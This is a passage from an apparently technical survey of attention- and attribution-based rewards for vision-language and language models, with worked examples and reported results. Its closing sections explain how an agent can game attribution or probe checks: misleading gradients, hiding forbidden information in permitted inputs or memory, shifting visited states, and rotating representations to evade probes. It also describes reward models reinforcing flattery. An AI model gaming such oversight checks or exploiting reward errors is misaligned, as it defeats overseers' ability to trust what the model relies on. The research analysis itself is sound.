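Gong and colleagues used the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. They first trained each version to imitate 272,881 examples of written reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO on 8,080 questions, having it generate eight answers to each. Each question came with an image, a box around the relevant region, and the correct answer. The questions involved reading text and charts, noticing small details, and working out how objects relate to each other.

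They tested several variants of the larger model on ten benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from their published scores and exclude the MME benchmark because it uses a different scale.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 |
| After imitation only | 66.0 |
| Imitation and GRPO, no saliency reward | 67.1 |
| Full Saliency-R1 | 68.6 |
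| Saliency reward only, no accuracy reward | 68.0 |
| Full reward, but with a plain attention map | 67.8 |
| Full reward, map of the reasoning tokens only | 66.6 |
| Full reward, map of the answer tokens only | 66.6 |
| Full reward without the imitation stage | 64.3 |

Adding the saliency reward to GRPO raised the average score across nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. More than half of this gain came from SalBench, a test of spotting the odd one out among similar objects, where the score rose from 56.5 to 63.7. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about 0.8 points. Two of the alternative saliency maps gave lower averages than GRPO with no saliency reward. The choice of map may matter that much, but differences of this size could also be due to chance, since Gong and colleagues report only one result per version.

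The saliency reward did change the maps. On test questions, the share of saliency inside the box was 19.3% for the original model, 23.7% after imitation, 25.3% after GRPO without the saliency reward, and 30.1% for Saliency-R1. The saliency reward therefore accounted for slightly less than half of the total increase, and about 70% of the saliency still fell outside the box. Twelve volunteers also rated the maps for ten examples, giving Saliency-R1 an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the original model. The maps looked more sensible to the volunteers, as expected given that the model was trained to produce sensible-looking maps.

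A later comparison found almost no gain in accuracy. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, retrained Saliency-R1 from its public code on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and tested it on 25 benchmarks. It averaged 63.6, compared with 63.5 for GRPO without an attention reward and 61.1 for the original model. Its advantage on SalBench reappeared, at 62.7 compared with 59.8, and accounts for practically all of its lead over GRPO, since gains and losses on the other 24 benchmarks roughly cancelled out. These results make a large general benefit unlikely, but they don't refute the original result, because Berger and colleagues were promoting a competing method and a newer model may have less to gain.

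### Wrong answers, large boxes and unused images

Saliency-R1 adds the saliency reward even when the answer is wrong. A correctly formatted wrong answer with a share of 0.9 gets a total reward of 1.9, while a correctly formatted right answer with a share of 0.1 gets 2.1. Because the share can't exceed 1, a wrong answer can't get a higher total than a right one with the same format reward. But if all eight answers are wrong, the saliency reward determines which of them become more likely, and the model may learn to repeat a mistake because its saliency map scored well.

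Even so, the version trained without any accuracy reward did well. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports a similar result from an ablation. A reward for attention to image regions worked about as well alone as with an accuracy reward, whereas the accuracy reward alone brought only marginal gains. One explanation is that a human-drawn box contains a lot of information about the answer, because finding where to look on a chart is part of answering a question about it. The reward may therefore teach the model about the task, as extra labels would, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the model has stopped relying on shortcuts.

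Saliency spread evenly over the image already gives a high share when the box is large. GRPO mostly removes this advantage by subtracting the group average, because all eight answers have the same box. The remaining problem is that the shares can differ only slightly between answers when the box is large. If the answers are all right or all wrong, dividing by σ scales these small differences up to the same size as large ones. A box around the whole image would have no effect, since every answer would have a share of 1.

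More seriously, the share doesn't depend on how much the model used the image. Suppose one answer gets a total contribution of 10 from the image, with 3 inside the box, and another gets 0.01, with 0.009 inside. The first has a share of 0.3 and the second has 0.9, although the second hardly used the image. Gong and colleagues expect answers that bypass the written reasoning to have low scores, but such an answer can still have a high share if most of the little information that passes through the reasoning comes from the box.

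The share can also rise because of where objects usually are in photographs. Berger and colleagues measured attention in four vision-language models and found that patches along the image border received 1.18 to 1.50 times as much attention as an even spread would give them. In every model, the patch with the most attention was in a corner. Human-drawn boxes covered border patches about half as often as an average patch. A model could therefore raise its overlap with the boxes by moving attention away from the corners in every image, without locating the relevant object. Saliency-R1 may be less prone to this than a reward based on plain attention, because a corner patch can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little to the output.

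### Choosing the regions from the model's own reasoning

Berger and colleagues avoid human-drawn boxes. Their method, Self-Saliency, divides the reasoning into steps and picks out those that describe the image. If a step mentions a red car, a separate object-finding program draws a box around the car. The score for the step is

average attention inside the boxes / highest attention anywhere in the image

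The program measures attention in only two of the model's attention components, which Berger and colleagues chose because their scores correlated best with correct answers. They add the score, weighted by 0.4, to the accuracy and format rewards.

Self-Saliency averaged 64.3 on the 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 without the attention reward. A version that used boxes based on the question's wording averaged 63.3. Another that used a fixed rectangle in the middle of every image averaged 63.4, so moving attention towards the centre doesn't explain the gain.

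Berger and colleagues then tested whether the reward had changed the model's attention or its text. The trained model's reasoning was about a third shorter and referred to larger regions, so they gave the same 200 pieces of reasoning to the trained model and to the model from before the GRPO stage. The two attention components that the reward measures attended no more to the mentioned regions than they had before that stage. Average attention to those regions across all components in the same layer rose slightly but significantly.

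This is expected from GRPO, which makes high-scoring text more likely but treats the attention score as a constant. The model mostly learned to write about things that the two components were already attending to. This can make the reasoning describe the model's attention more accurately, which is useful, but it doesn't require the model to attend to better evidence. The model also chooses its own reference regions here, so the comparison within a group no longer cancels differences between boxes, and the model can improve its score by mentioning things that are easier to match.

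Results on HallusionBench, which tests for errors caused by visual illusions and for answers based on language habits rather than the image, are a reason for caution. The original model scored 63.2, the model trained without an attention reward scored 57.1, and Self-Saliency scored 55.7. Most of the decline came from the rest of the training, but the attention reward didn't reverse it. Saliency-R1 scored 58.3 in the same comparison.

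### An attention reward with a noisy control

In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) tested a reward that needs neither boxes nor an object finder. They trained Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo 2 on about 2,000 illustrated physics problems. Most of the images are diagrams on a white background, so the program treats every pixel that isn't nearly white as foreground. For each word the model writes, the program takes the last layer's attention map and rescales it so that the lowest patch is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is the rescaled map's average value over the foreground, averaged over all the words.

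Lilienthal and colleagues describe this as the fraction of attention that falls on the foreground, but their formula does not compute that fraction. Suppose an image has two foreground patches with heights of 1 and 0.5, and two white patches with heights of 0. The reward is 0.75. If one white patch rises to 0.9, the foreground's share of the attention falls from 100% to 62.5%, but the reward is still 0.75. Attention to white patches therefore lowers the reward only if it changes the scale of the map.

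The best evidence about this reward comes from the control experiments. In the first, the researchers added new random noise to the attention map for each answer before computing the reward. This kept the reward's formula and range but weakened its connection to the model's attention. In the second, they kept the real attention map but replaced the foreground mask with randomly chosen patches, the same ones for every answer about an image. The table shows results for Molmo 2, averaged over three sets of physics questions. A language model not used in training judged the answers.

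| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.2% |
| Format and accuracy | 10.7% |
| Format, accuracy and attention | 11.5% |
| The same, low noise (0.1) | 6.6% |
| The same, medium noise (0.5) | 5.5% |
| The same, high noise (1.0) | 4.8% |
| Random mask with the same area as the foreground | 12.1% |
| Random mask over 10% of patches | 11.5% |
| Random mask over 25% of patches | 11.4% |
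| Random mask over 50% of patches | 11.5% |

Even low noise left the model less accurate than before training. Accuracy fell further on each of the three sets of questions as the noise increased. Lilienthal and colleagues suggest that the noise added variation to the reward that was unrelated to the quality of the answers.

GRPO's division by σ probably made this worse. These physics problems were hard for the models, and in training runs with a more detailed reward, all eight answers in a group were equally right or wrong in 60% to 78% of groups. If the answers in such a group are also equally well formatted, the noisy attention score alone determines the advantages. Training then pushes the model at full strength towards answers whose scores were high by chance. An attribution method with large measurement errors could cause the same problem, and choosing a smaller L wouldn't prevent it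 in these groups.

The noise control shows that a meaningless reward can do harm, but not that the original reward made the model look at the right things. The random masks test that better, and they worked as well as the real foreground. Judging by the formula, this is probably because the average height over a random set of patches is roughly the average over the whole attention map, so each version rewards much the same property wherever the mask lies. Unlike the main runs, the control runs also gave no reward for badly formatted answers, but this can't explain the effect of the noise, because the runs with random masks had the same rule.

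The attention reward may not have helped. Its gain on Molmo 2, from 10.7% to 11.5%, is smaller than the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.3 percentage points. On Gemma 4, adding it lowered the average from 20.9% to 20.1%, also within the normal variation. Without the accuracy reward, the attention reward was no better than the format reward alone. This differs from the result for Saliency-R1 trained on saliency alone, which would make sense if the human-drawn boxes supplied the useful information, since a mask that only separates ink from paper doesn't show which part of a diagram matters for a question.

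The location of the foreground can't explain Molmo 2's higher accuracy on questions about spatial relations, which had seemed to support the idea that the reward improved the model's use of the diagrams. Accuracy rose from 10.8% to 13.5%, but random masks over 25% and 50% of the patches gave 13.5% and 14.3% on the same questions.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Saliency-R1 and Self-Saliency concern the link between the image and the text. But a model can write sensible reasoning about an image and then choose its answer without relying on that reasoning. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in language models by rewarding reasoning that influences the final answer.

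*AtManRL* finds the influential parts of the reasoning by training an additive attention mask. Such a mask adds a number mⱼ to a token's attention score before the softmax, so the weight on token j becomes proportional to

exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + mⱼ)

If mⱼ is 0, the token's score doesn't change. If two tokens would each have a weight of 0.5, adding −3 to the first one's score reduces its weight to about 0.05. A large negative number effectively removes the token. Because the numbers can change gradually, a program can learn them with gradients instead of deleting every combination of words in turn. The trained mask identifies the tokens that are crucial to the correct answer, and the reward for the reasoning comes from this mask.

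Hiding words from the network is closer to an intervention than reading the attention weights is, because it tests whether the answer changes when the network can no longer use those words. It can distinguish reasoning that the answer depends on from reasoning that merely accompanies it. If a model writes ten lines of arithmetic and then gives the answer it would have given anyway, hiding those lines would leave the answer unchanged, so they should not be rewarded.

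But an answer can depend on bad reasoning. If a model guesses "12" in its first line and copies it at the end, the answer depends heavily on that line. If it chooses an answer because of an irrelevant cue and writes the cue down, the answer depends on the written cue. Rewarding the text's influence on the answer makes the text a better guide to how the model reached that answer, but a person or another program still has to judge whether the reasons are good.

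*Faithful-MR1* (2026) combines a counterfactual test with an attention reward. The test identifies the words in the reasoning that depend on the image. The method then compares the average attention to the image at those words with the average at all other words, and gives a fixed bonus if the result exceeds a threshold. It gives the bonus only for correct answers, so unlike Saliency-R1, it can't reinforce a wrong answer for having a good attention pattern.

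The counterfactual test also makes the reward more selective. When a model writes "the sign is red", it needs the image for "red" but not for "the". A reward for attention throughout the text would encourage it to attend to the image at both words. But *Faithful-MR1* still uses attention for the final score, and the model can improve the comparison by attending less to the image at the other words. The bonus also depends on total attention to the image, regardless of which part the model used.

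### Removing an input and measuring the change

Removing an input and recomputing the answer's probability measures more directly how much the answer depends on that input. If "yellow" has a probability of 0.8 with the photograph and 0.2 with a blank image, the photograph made that answer four times as likely. If the probability drops only to 0.78, the model would probably have written "yellow" anyway, even if all its attention was on the banana in the photograph.

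Self-aligned reward, a 2025 method for training language models, does this by comparing an answer's *perplexity* with and without the question. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. If it is 8 without the question and 2 with it, the reward is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Generic padding is almost as predictable without the question, so an answer full of it scores lower. If the question is about an image, though, an answer could get a high reward just by following from the question's wording, so the designer would have to remove the image instead.

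Perception-aware policy optimisation, also from 2025, hides some of the image patches and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's word probabilities with the full image and with the partly hidden one. Training increases this divergence along with the ordinary GRPO objective. The divergence is a term in the objective rather than a reward, so its derivative can change the weights directly, as a loss penalty does. But the divergence also grows if the model becomes erratic whenever patches are missing, so a larger value doesn't always mean better use of the image.

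SelfCite (2025) applies removal to citations. A language model answers a question about a long document and cites the sentences that support each statement. The program computes the statement's probability under three conditions: with the whole document, with the cited sentences removed, and with only the cited sentences. Suppose these probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. The drop after removal is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the change when only the citation remains is ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The reward is their sum, 1.10. The probability with the whole document cancels out, which leaves

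reward = ln p(statement | cited sentences only) − ln p(statement | everything else)

Using both conditions helps when the evidence is redundant. If the document states the same fact in two sentences and the model cites only one, removing that sentence barely changes the statement's probability. But the cited sentence is enough to support the statement, so the first term is still high. A reward based on removal alone would give the citation almost no credit, just as hiding one road sign cue at a time made both cues look irrelevant.

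SelfCite trains the model to cite more accurately the sentences that a given statement depends on, but it does not change which sentences those are. Changing them would require comparing different statements or different reasoning, as GRPO does, along with some independent judgement of which evidence is relevant.

### Attention compared with removal

Attention weights take little compute to obtain, but they are only loosely related to how much a model's output depends on each part of its input. Gong and colleagues tested this by deleting pixels from photographs with captions. They used a scale on which 100 means the model's output is as likely as with the full photograph and 0 means it is as likely as with a blank one. Removing the 5% of pixels with the highest raw attention lowered the score to 84.4, while removing the 5% that ranked highest in Saliency-R1's contribution map lowered it to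 71.0. Both maps highlighted pixels that affected the output, but the contribution map found more important ones.

A rise in attention after training is also weak evidence that an attention reward worked. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, attention to the image during reasoning increased in the middle and later layers across different training recipes. Improvements on the paper's finer-grained measures were inconsistent. Testing an attention reward therefore requires a comparison with the same training without that reward, as in the comparison of 25.3% and 30.1% for Saliency-R1.

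Removal measures dependence more directly, but the output may change only because the damaged image looks unfamiliar, as with a smudged Pong screen. Removing the whole image also can't show which part mattered. If a model recognises a boat by the water around it, removing the whole image will still lower the probability of "boat", and the reward will be high for the wrong reason.

A designer who has boxes could blank out the inside and the outside of the box separately. For the boat, blanking out the water should barely affect the answer, and blanking out the boat should affect it a lot. This takes two extra runs of the model per answer, which are fairly quick because the model only scores existing text rather than writing new text. The result would depend on both which region the model used and how much it used it, whereas Saliency-R1's ratio depends only on the region.

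Gong and colleagues ran a similar test after training, adding noise inside or outside the boxes. Light noise inside the boxes lowered the original model's accuracy from 70.8% to 60.8%, and Saliency-R1's from 74.4% to 58.0%. Saliency-R1 therefore depended more on the marked regions. Heavy noise outside the boxes lowered each model's accuracy by 15.4 percentage points, which doesn't support their statement that background noise harmed Saliency-R1 less than the original model. They didn't include the version trained without the saliency reward in this test, so the rest of the training could also have caused Saliency-R1's greater dependence on the marked regions.

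## Attributing the reward model instead of the agent

Language models usually learn from human preferences through a second model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a *reward model* to give the preferred answer the higher score r. The training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each word (strictly, each token) is an action, but the score arrives only after the last word. Several methods therefore attribute the score to the words of the answer and give each word its own reward. These methods use the same tools as an attribution reward, but they explain the reward model's output rather than the agent's choice.

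### Splitting one score among four words

Suppose a model writes the film review "Not boring, but long", and the reward model scores it 1.0. Koo and colleagues would first compute SHAP or LIME attributions by hiding some of the words and scoring the rest. Say "Not" alone scores −0.2, "boring" alone scores −0.8, and the two together score 1.2. The word "but" never changes the score, and "long" always lowers it by 0.2.

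"Not" adds −0.2 if it comes before "boring" and 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. "Boring" adds −0.8 if it comes before "not" and 1.4 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The four values sum to 1.0.

Koo and colleagues then apply a softmax, which turns the attributions into positive shares, and multiply each share by the score to get a reward for each word. They mix these word rewards with the original reward at the end of the answer. In the last row of the table, the word rewards have a weight of 0.8 and the original reward has a weight of 0.2.

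| | Not | boring | but | long | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| After the softmax | 0.437 | 0.240 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 1.0 |
| Mixed with the original reward | 0.350 | 0.192 | 0.142 | 0.316 | 1.0 |

The softmax discards the sign, so "long" gets a positive reward although it lowered the score. The problem is worse when the whole answer has a negative score. If two words have attributions of 0.5 and −1.5, the total is −1.0 and the softmax gives them shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The helpful word gets a reward of −0.88 and the harmful one only −0.12. Average scores in the experiments were well above zero, so negative totals may have been rare.

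To choose the weights, Koo and colleagues use *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method for settings that take a lot of computation to test. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to estimate how well untested weights would do and how uncertain each estimate is, and tries the most promising ones. They ran 25 trials, each of which trained the language model on 80 samples and measured its average reward on validation prompts. They then ran full training with the best weights.

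The table shows some of their results on two collections of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answer to the answer it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Reward during training | Score, helpfulness data | Win rate | Score, UltraFeedback | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
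| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP, tuned weight | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

Combining SHAP and LIME gave the highest scores on both collections. Adding attention as a third source made all four scores worse, although giving attention a weight of zero would have reproduced the SHAP and LIME combination. The search evidently missed good weights, and Koo and colleagues acknowledge that 25 trials may be too few.

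### Attention, phrases and gradients

The attention version comes from an earlier paper, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The method averages the attention weights in the reward model's last layer over its attention heads and gives each word the corresponding fraction of the score, which takes almost no extra computation.

On a film review task, the method needed fewer than half as many training steps as the original reward to reach the same level. Chan and colleagues also tested an even split, which contains no information about which words mattered. On a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the original reward, 6.44 with the even split and 6.55 with attention. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from spreading the reward across the words rather than from identifying which words mattered.

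Attention weights are never negative, so good and bad words in the same answer get rewards of the same sign. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the Shapley values themselves as rewards, without a softmax. In the paper's film review example, the phrase "disturbing to sit through" gets negative rewards and "moving" gets a large positive one, whereas the attention method gives much of the reward to the final full stop.

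SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) can divide the score among words, phrases or whole sentences. It hides a unit by replacing it with blank spaces. It also uses Owen values, an approximation that arranges the units in nested groups and hides or reveals distant groups as blocks. This reduces the number of texts to score from exponential to quadratic in the number of units. On a summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with words and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, though Cao and colleagues ran each only once for this comparison.

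| Task | Original reward | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These are reward model scores on test prompts. Other language models, acting as judges, preferred SCAR's summaries to those from the attention method 60.3% of the time and its dialogue answers 54.9% of the time. Against the original reward, the figures were 61.2% and 56.3%. SCAR's advantage in dialogue is small compared with the differences between papers. Koo and colleagues used the same 3-billion-parameter reward model and also trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, yet their version with the original reward scored 5.94, compared with 6.93 here.

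All these Shapley calculations work only if the reward model gives meaningful scores to texts with parts missing. Cao and colleagues point out that this rules out programs that only check a final answer, which are common in mathematics.

Gradients avoid scoring a separate text for every hidden word. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how the score would change if a token with internal vector e became an empty token with vector e₀:

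influence ≈ (e − e₀) · ∇R

where ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to e. They apply this to a process reward model, which scores the reasoning and not just the final answer. Compared with a reward for the outcome alone, their method gained 4.9% on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, and 11.5% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of splitting the score from the benefit of having a process reward model at all. *Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a similar calculation to a language model that judges answers. It multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the judge's decision and turns the results into shares with a softmax, so it loses the sign in the same way as the method of Koo and colleagues.

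### Does the best policy stay the same?

Koo and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all cite potential-based shaping to support their claim that word rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Koo and colleagues define the potential of an unfinished answer as the sum of its words' attributions, multiplied by a weight. The reward for each new word is then the increase in potential, as the shaping theorem requires when later rewards are not discounted.

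The theorem also requires the potential to depend only on the current state, which here is the text so far. But the program computes the attributions after the answer is complete. "Not" receives 0.9 when "boring" follows it and might receive −0.2 when another word does, so the unfinished answer "Not" has no single potential.

The proof in *SCAR* contains a simpler argument that doesn't need a potential. If the word rewards always sum exactly to the original score and the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards, every complete answer earns the same total as before, so the same policy has the highest average total. Shapley values sum to the full answer's score minus the blank text's score, which is why Cao and colleagues set the blank text's score to zero.

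Even so, the learning algorithm may not find that policy. PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm in these experiments, updates each word using only the rewards from that word onwards, because an action normally can't change earlier rewards. But in the film review, "boring" raises the Shapley value of "Not", which came before it, and the update for "boring" leaves out that gain and counts only 0.3 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.1. Suppose a different second word would have given the four words values of −0.2, 0.9, 0 and −0.2. That answer scores only 0.5, but the update for its second word counts 0.7, so the algorithm would favour the worse answer. It would still do so if a fifth of the reward were kept at the end, as SCAR does in two of its three tasks, because the numbers would become 0.28 and 0.66. SCAR's good results suggest that such cases didn't dominate its training, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

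### Separating skill from luck

A return can also depend on chance, and dividing up a reward model's score does not address this. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the return among an agent's actions by replaying the episode with some of the actions replaced. The replay keeps the same random events as long as it follows the original course, so the difference between the two returns reflects the actions more than luck.

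In one example, an agent makes two decisions at random. The first leads to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the reward is 1 if the second decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin flip sets the reward to 1 or 0, and the second decision has no effect.

Suppose the agent takes the skill branch and earns 1. Redrawing only the first decision lowers the expected return to 0.75, while redrawing the second, alone or with the first, lowers it to 0.5. The Shapley formula therefore gives the first decision a credit of 0.125 and the second 0.375. On the luck branch, the second decision always gets 0. The first gets 0.25 if the coin flip is a win and −0.25 if it is a loss, which averages to zero. With an ordinary return, both decisions would get the full credit of 1 after every winning flip.

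Li and colleagues prove that this redistribution does not change which policy is best. During training they draw the replacement actions from the agent's current policy instead of using blanks, which also leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. How much credit each step gets depends on the replacement actions. In a small game where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, random replacements spread the credit almost evenly over the 13 steps. When the replacements came from a policy that could already walk to the goal, the steps after the door got almost no credit.

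In a 100-step version of the skill and luck task, several older methods matched or beat the new one when the rewards had no added noise. With noise of standard deviation 3, the new method did best and ordinary PPO failed. In a second task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct moves in a row while resisting smaller immediate rewards. Every run began with one successful example in memory. Only the new method still worked beyond 10 moves, though it also needed a special way of replaying important experience. It used fewer episodes than the other methods, but it simulated 16 alternatives per episode, so it didn't use less simulation overall.

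### Which words earned the reward, and why the agent chose them

None of these methods measures what the agent relied on. The words of an answer are inputs to the reward model, but they are the agent's outputs. If a vision-language model is asked the color of a banana in a photograph and correctly answers "yellow", the word gets the same reward whether the model used the photograph or assumed that bananas are yellow. In Pong, counterfactual credit would identify the move that saved the point, but not whether the agent based it on the ball or the opponent's paddle.

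The reward model can also score an answer highly for the wrong reasons. Suppose the answer "Great question! It's Paris" scores 1.0, and the attributions are 0.3 each for "Great" and "question", 0 for "It's" and 0.4 for "Paris". Rewarding each word by its attribution then reinforces flattery more precisely than a single score would. Preserving the best policy doesn't prevent this, because the best policy under this reward model includes the flattery.

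Chan and colleagues acknowledge that faster optimisation could make a model exploit such errors more, though they saw no sign of it. In Koo and colleagues' experiments on the helpfulness data, SHAP with a fixed weight had almost the same score as the original reward and a higher win rate. On UltraFeedback, it had a higher score but a lower win rate, as would be expected if the model had learned to raise the reward model's score at the expense of quality.

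### Finding and correcting the reward model's errors

Attributions are more useful for rewarding an agent for the right reasons when people use them to inspect the reward model before training the agent. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in simple games and examined them with gradients, blurring and hand-made inputs. The networks learned from the games' true rewards, so their errors didn't come from careless human feedback.

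In one game, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for moving onto a goal square, which it then covers. The reward model received the images before and after each move. Its gradients were large only for the second image, although the correct rule needs the first image to tell where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model only checked whether a goal was visible, and confirmed this with images that couldn't occur in the game. The model predicted a reward close to 1 when they deleted the goal, and about 0 when they added a second goal, even if the agent had just reached the first.

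An agent trained with this faulty reward did almost as well as one trained with the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals, because reaching a goal still earned slightly more than not reaching one. If the game had contained an object that removed every goal, the agent would have had an incentive to go to it instead.

In the submarine game Seaquest, blurring showed that the network relied most on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball. Hiding the display made the Seaquest predictions much noisier. The return of an agent trained on those predictions fell by 24%, from 712 to 540, but the return of an agent trained on the true reward fell by 47%, from 1,746 to 934. Noisier predictions therefore can't explain the whole decline in the first agent's return.

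Michaud and colleagues conclude that importance maps can suggest what a reward model relies on, but not how an agent trained with it will behave. For example, multiplying every reward by ten greatly changes the model's output but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may barely change the output, but it can change the best policy. They recommend using the maps to form a hypothesis and then testing it with altered inputs.

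*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates such tests for language. An explainer model proposes a reason why one answer scored higher than another, such as its use of examples. The program adds that property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, then scores both again. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the explanation counts as well supported, and the explainer learns to prefer such explanations. The method tests the reward model by intervention but does not change it.

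Correcting the reward model requires new information. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains an answer's high score by finding the human comparisons in the training data that most resemble the answer. A designer can then check whether those comparisons were misleading. The explanation may be inaccurate if even the nearest comparison is far from the answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the features that its learned reward captures incorrectly and requests demonstrations that cover them. A user study retrains the reward on people's demonstrations to test whether they are more useful after the robot's request than after people only watch the robot.

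A penalty on attributions is also easier to apply to a reward model than to an agent. The reward model learns from labelled comparisons, much as a classifier does, so a designer could adapt the "right for the right reasons" loss to penalise its reliance on flattering words. This wouldn't work for a property such as length, which doesn't belong to any single word. The designer would instead need comparisons in which the shorter answer is better.

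## How the score can rise while the reasons stay wrong

Suppose 100 Pong agents are trained on the task reward alone. Sixty watch the ball and forty watch the opponent's paddle, and thirty of those forty have a low overlap score. A designer who discards the low scorers keeps 70 agents, 60 of which (86%) watch the ball. The other ten pass because attributions contain errors even before anyone trains on them. For example, *reward-lens* (2026) found that linear attribution did not predict causal importance in two reward models.

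Suppose the designer instead adds the overlap score to the reward and continues training until all 100 agents score highly. The thirty low scorers may have learned to watch the ball, or only their attributions may have changed. Between 60 and 90 agents now watch the ball, and the score can't show how many because it is high for all of them. The 86% figure came from agents that weren't trained to score highly, so it no longer applies.

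### Three ways to raise the score in Pong

The measured attribution can move to the ball while the agent goes on following the opponent. Gradients are easy to mislead in this way because they only reflect tiny changes in the input. With x₁ for the ball's height and x₂ for the opponent's, as before, suppose training replaces the toy policy's weighted sum with

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) · exp(−100(x₁ − x₂)²)

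When the ball and the opponent are at the same height, the second term is zero and the policy plays exactly like one that copies the opponent. But the gradient of the sum is 1 for the ball and 0 for the opponent, so the overlap score is perfect. If the ball is up (1) and the opponent is down (−1), the exponential is almost zero and the sum is −1, so the agent follows the opponent down with probability 0.73. The opponent's slight lag in the real game wouldn't change the score much, since the ball's share is still 0.88 when the heights differ by 0.02.

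Shapley values with independent filling would expose this policy by giving the ball 0 and the opponent 1. But they can be misleading too, because a filled-in ball may jump across the screen between one stacked frame and the next, which a real ball never does. A network could follow the ball whenever it sees such a jump and follow the opponent the rest of the time.

An ordinary policy-gradient update is unlikely to find these policies, but a loss penalty could lead directly to them because it uses the derivative of the attribution. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay on training with such signals, describes the same weakness in *probes*, small classifiers that detect a concept in a network's internal activity. If training penalises whatever triggers the probe, gradient descent can evade it by slightly rotating one internal representation, which is much easier than changing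 a large circuit. Such a rotation wouldn't make an input-to-output attribution misleading, but a narrow extra term like the one above would.

Information about the opponent can also reach the policy through a permitted input, as when an agent's position in a corridor recorded a forbidden signal. In Pong, the agent's own paddle can carry this information. Suppose the agent uses the opponent's position in one decision out of ten, whenever the ball crosses certain columns of the screen. In the other nine, it repeats its last movement, which it can read from its own paddle in the four stacked frames. The attribution falls on the opponent in one decision and on permitted features in nine, so the average overlap score is 0.9. With L = 3 and T = 0.8, the agent receives a bonus of 0.3, although the opponent's position determined all ten moves.

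An agent can more easily score well for the wrong reasons if it has memory, an internal state carried from frame to frame. If it stores the opponent's height and uses it one frame later, the opponent on the current screen gets no attribution. Suppose the agent's own paddle has an attribution of 0.4 and the memory has 0.6. A program that only considers the screen calculates an overlap score of 1. Counting the memory as a forbidden input lowers the score to 0.4, but it would also penalise an agent for remembering the ball. The program can tell these cases apart by tracing the attribution back through the memory to earlier frames, which takes more computation.

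Finally, the agent can raise its score by changing which states it visits, without changing how it decides in them. Suppose it watches the opponent while the ball approaches, with an overlap score of 0.3, and re-centres its own paddle while the ball moves away, with a score of 0.9. If each phase takes 20 decisions, the average is 0.6. If the agent could play shots that take twice as long to reach the opponent, it would make 40 high-scoring decisions for every 20 low-scoring ones, and the average would rise to 0.7. With L = 3, this adds 0.3 per rally. An ordinary policy-gradient method could easily find this strategy, since it only requires different shots. The designer could detect it by measuring the score on a fixed set of recorded states, where the average would stay at 0.6.

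### Whether an improvement carries over to other explainers

These examples show what can happen, but not how often. The best related measurements come from image classifiers. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods of correcting a classifier with feedback on its explanations. They then inspected each corrected network with three explainers, or attribution methods: input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME.

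Their measure of wrong reasons, WR, starts from a region that the network should ignore. The program sets negative attributions to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. It counts a pixel as active if its value exceeds a threshold α, which can be the average over all the maps in the test set. Then

WR = active pixels in the wrong region / all pixels in the wrong region

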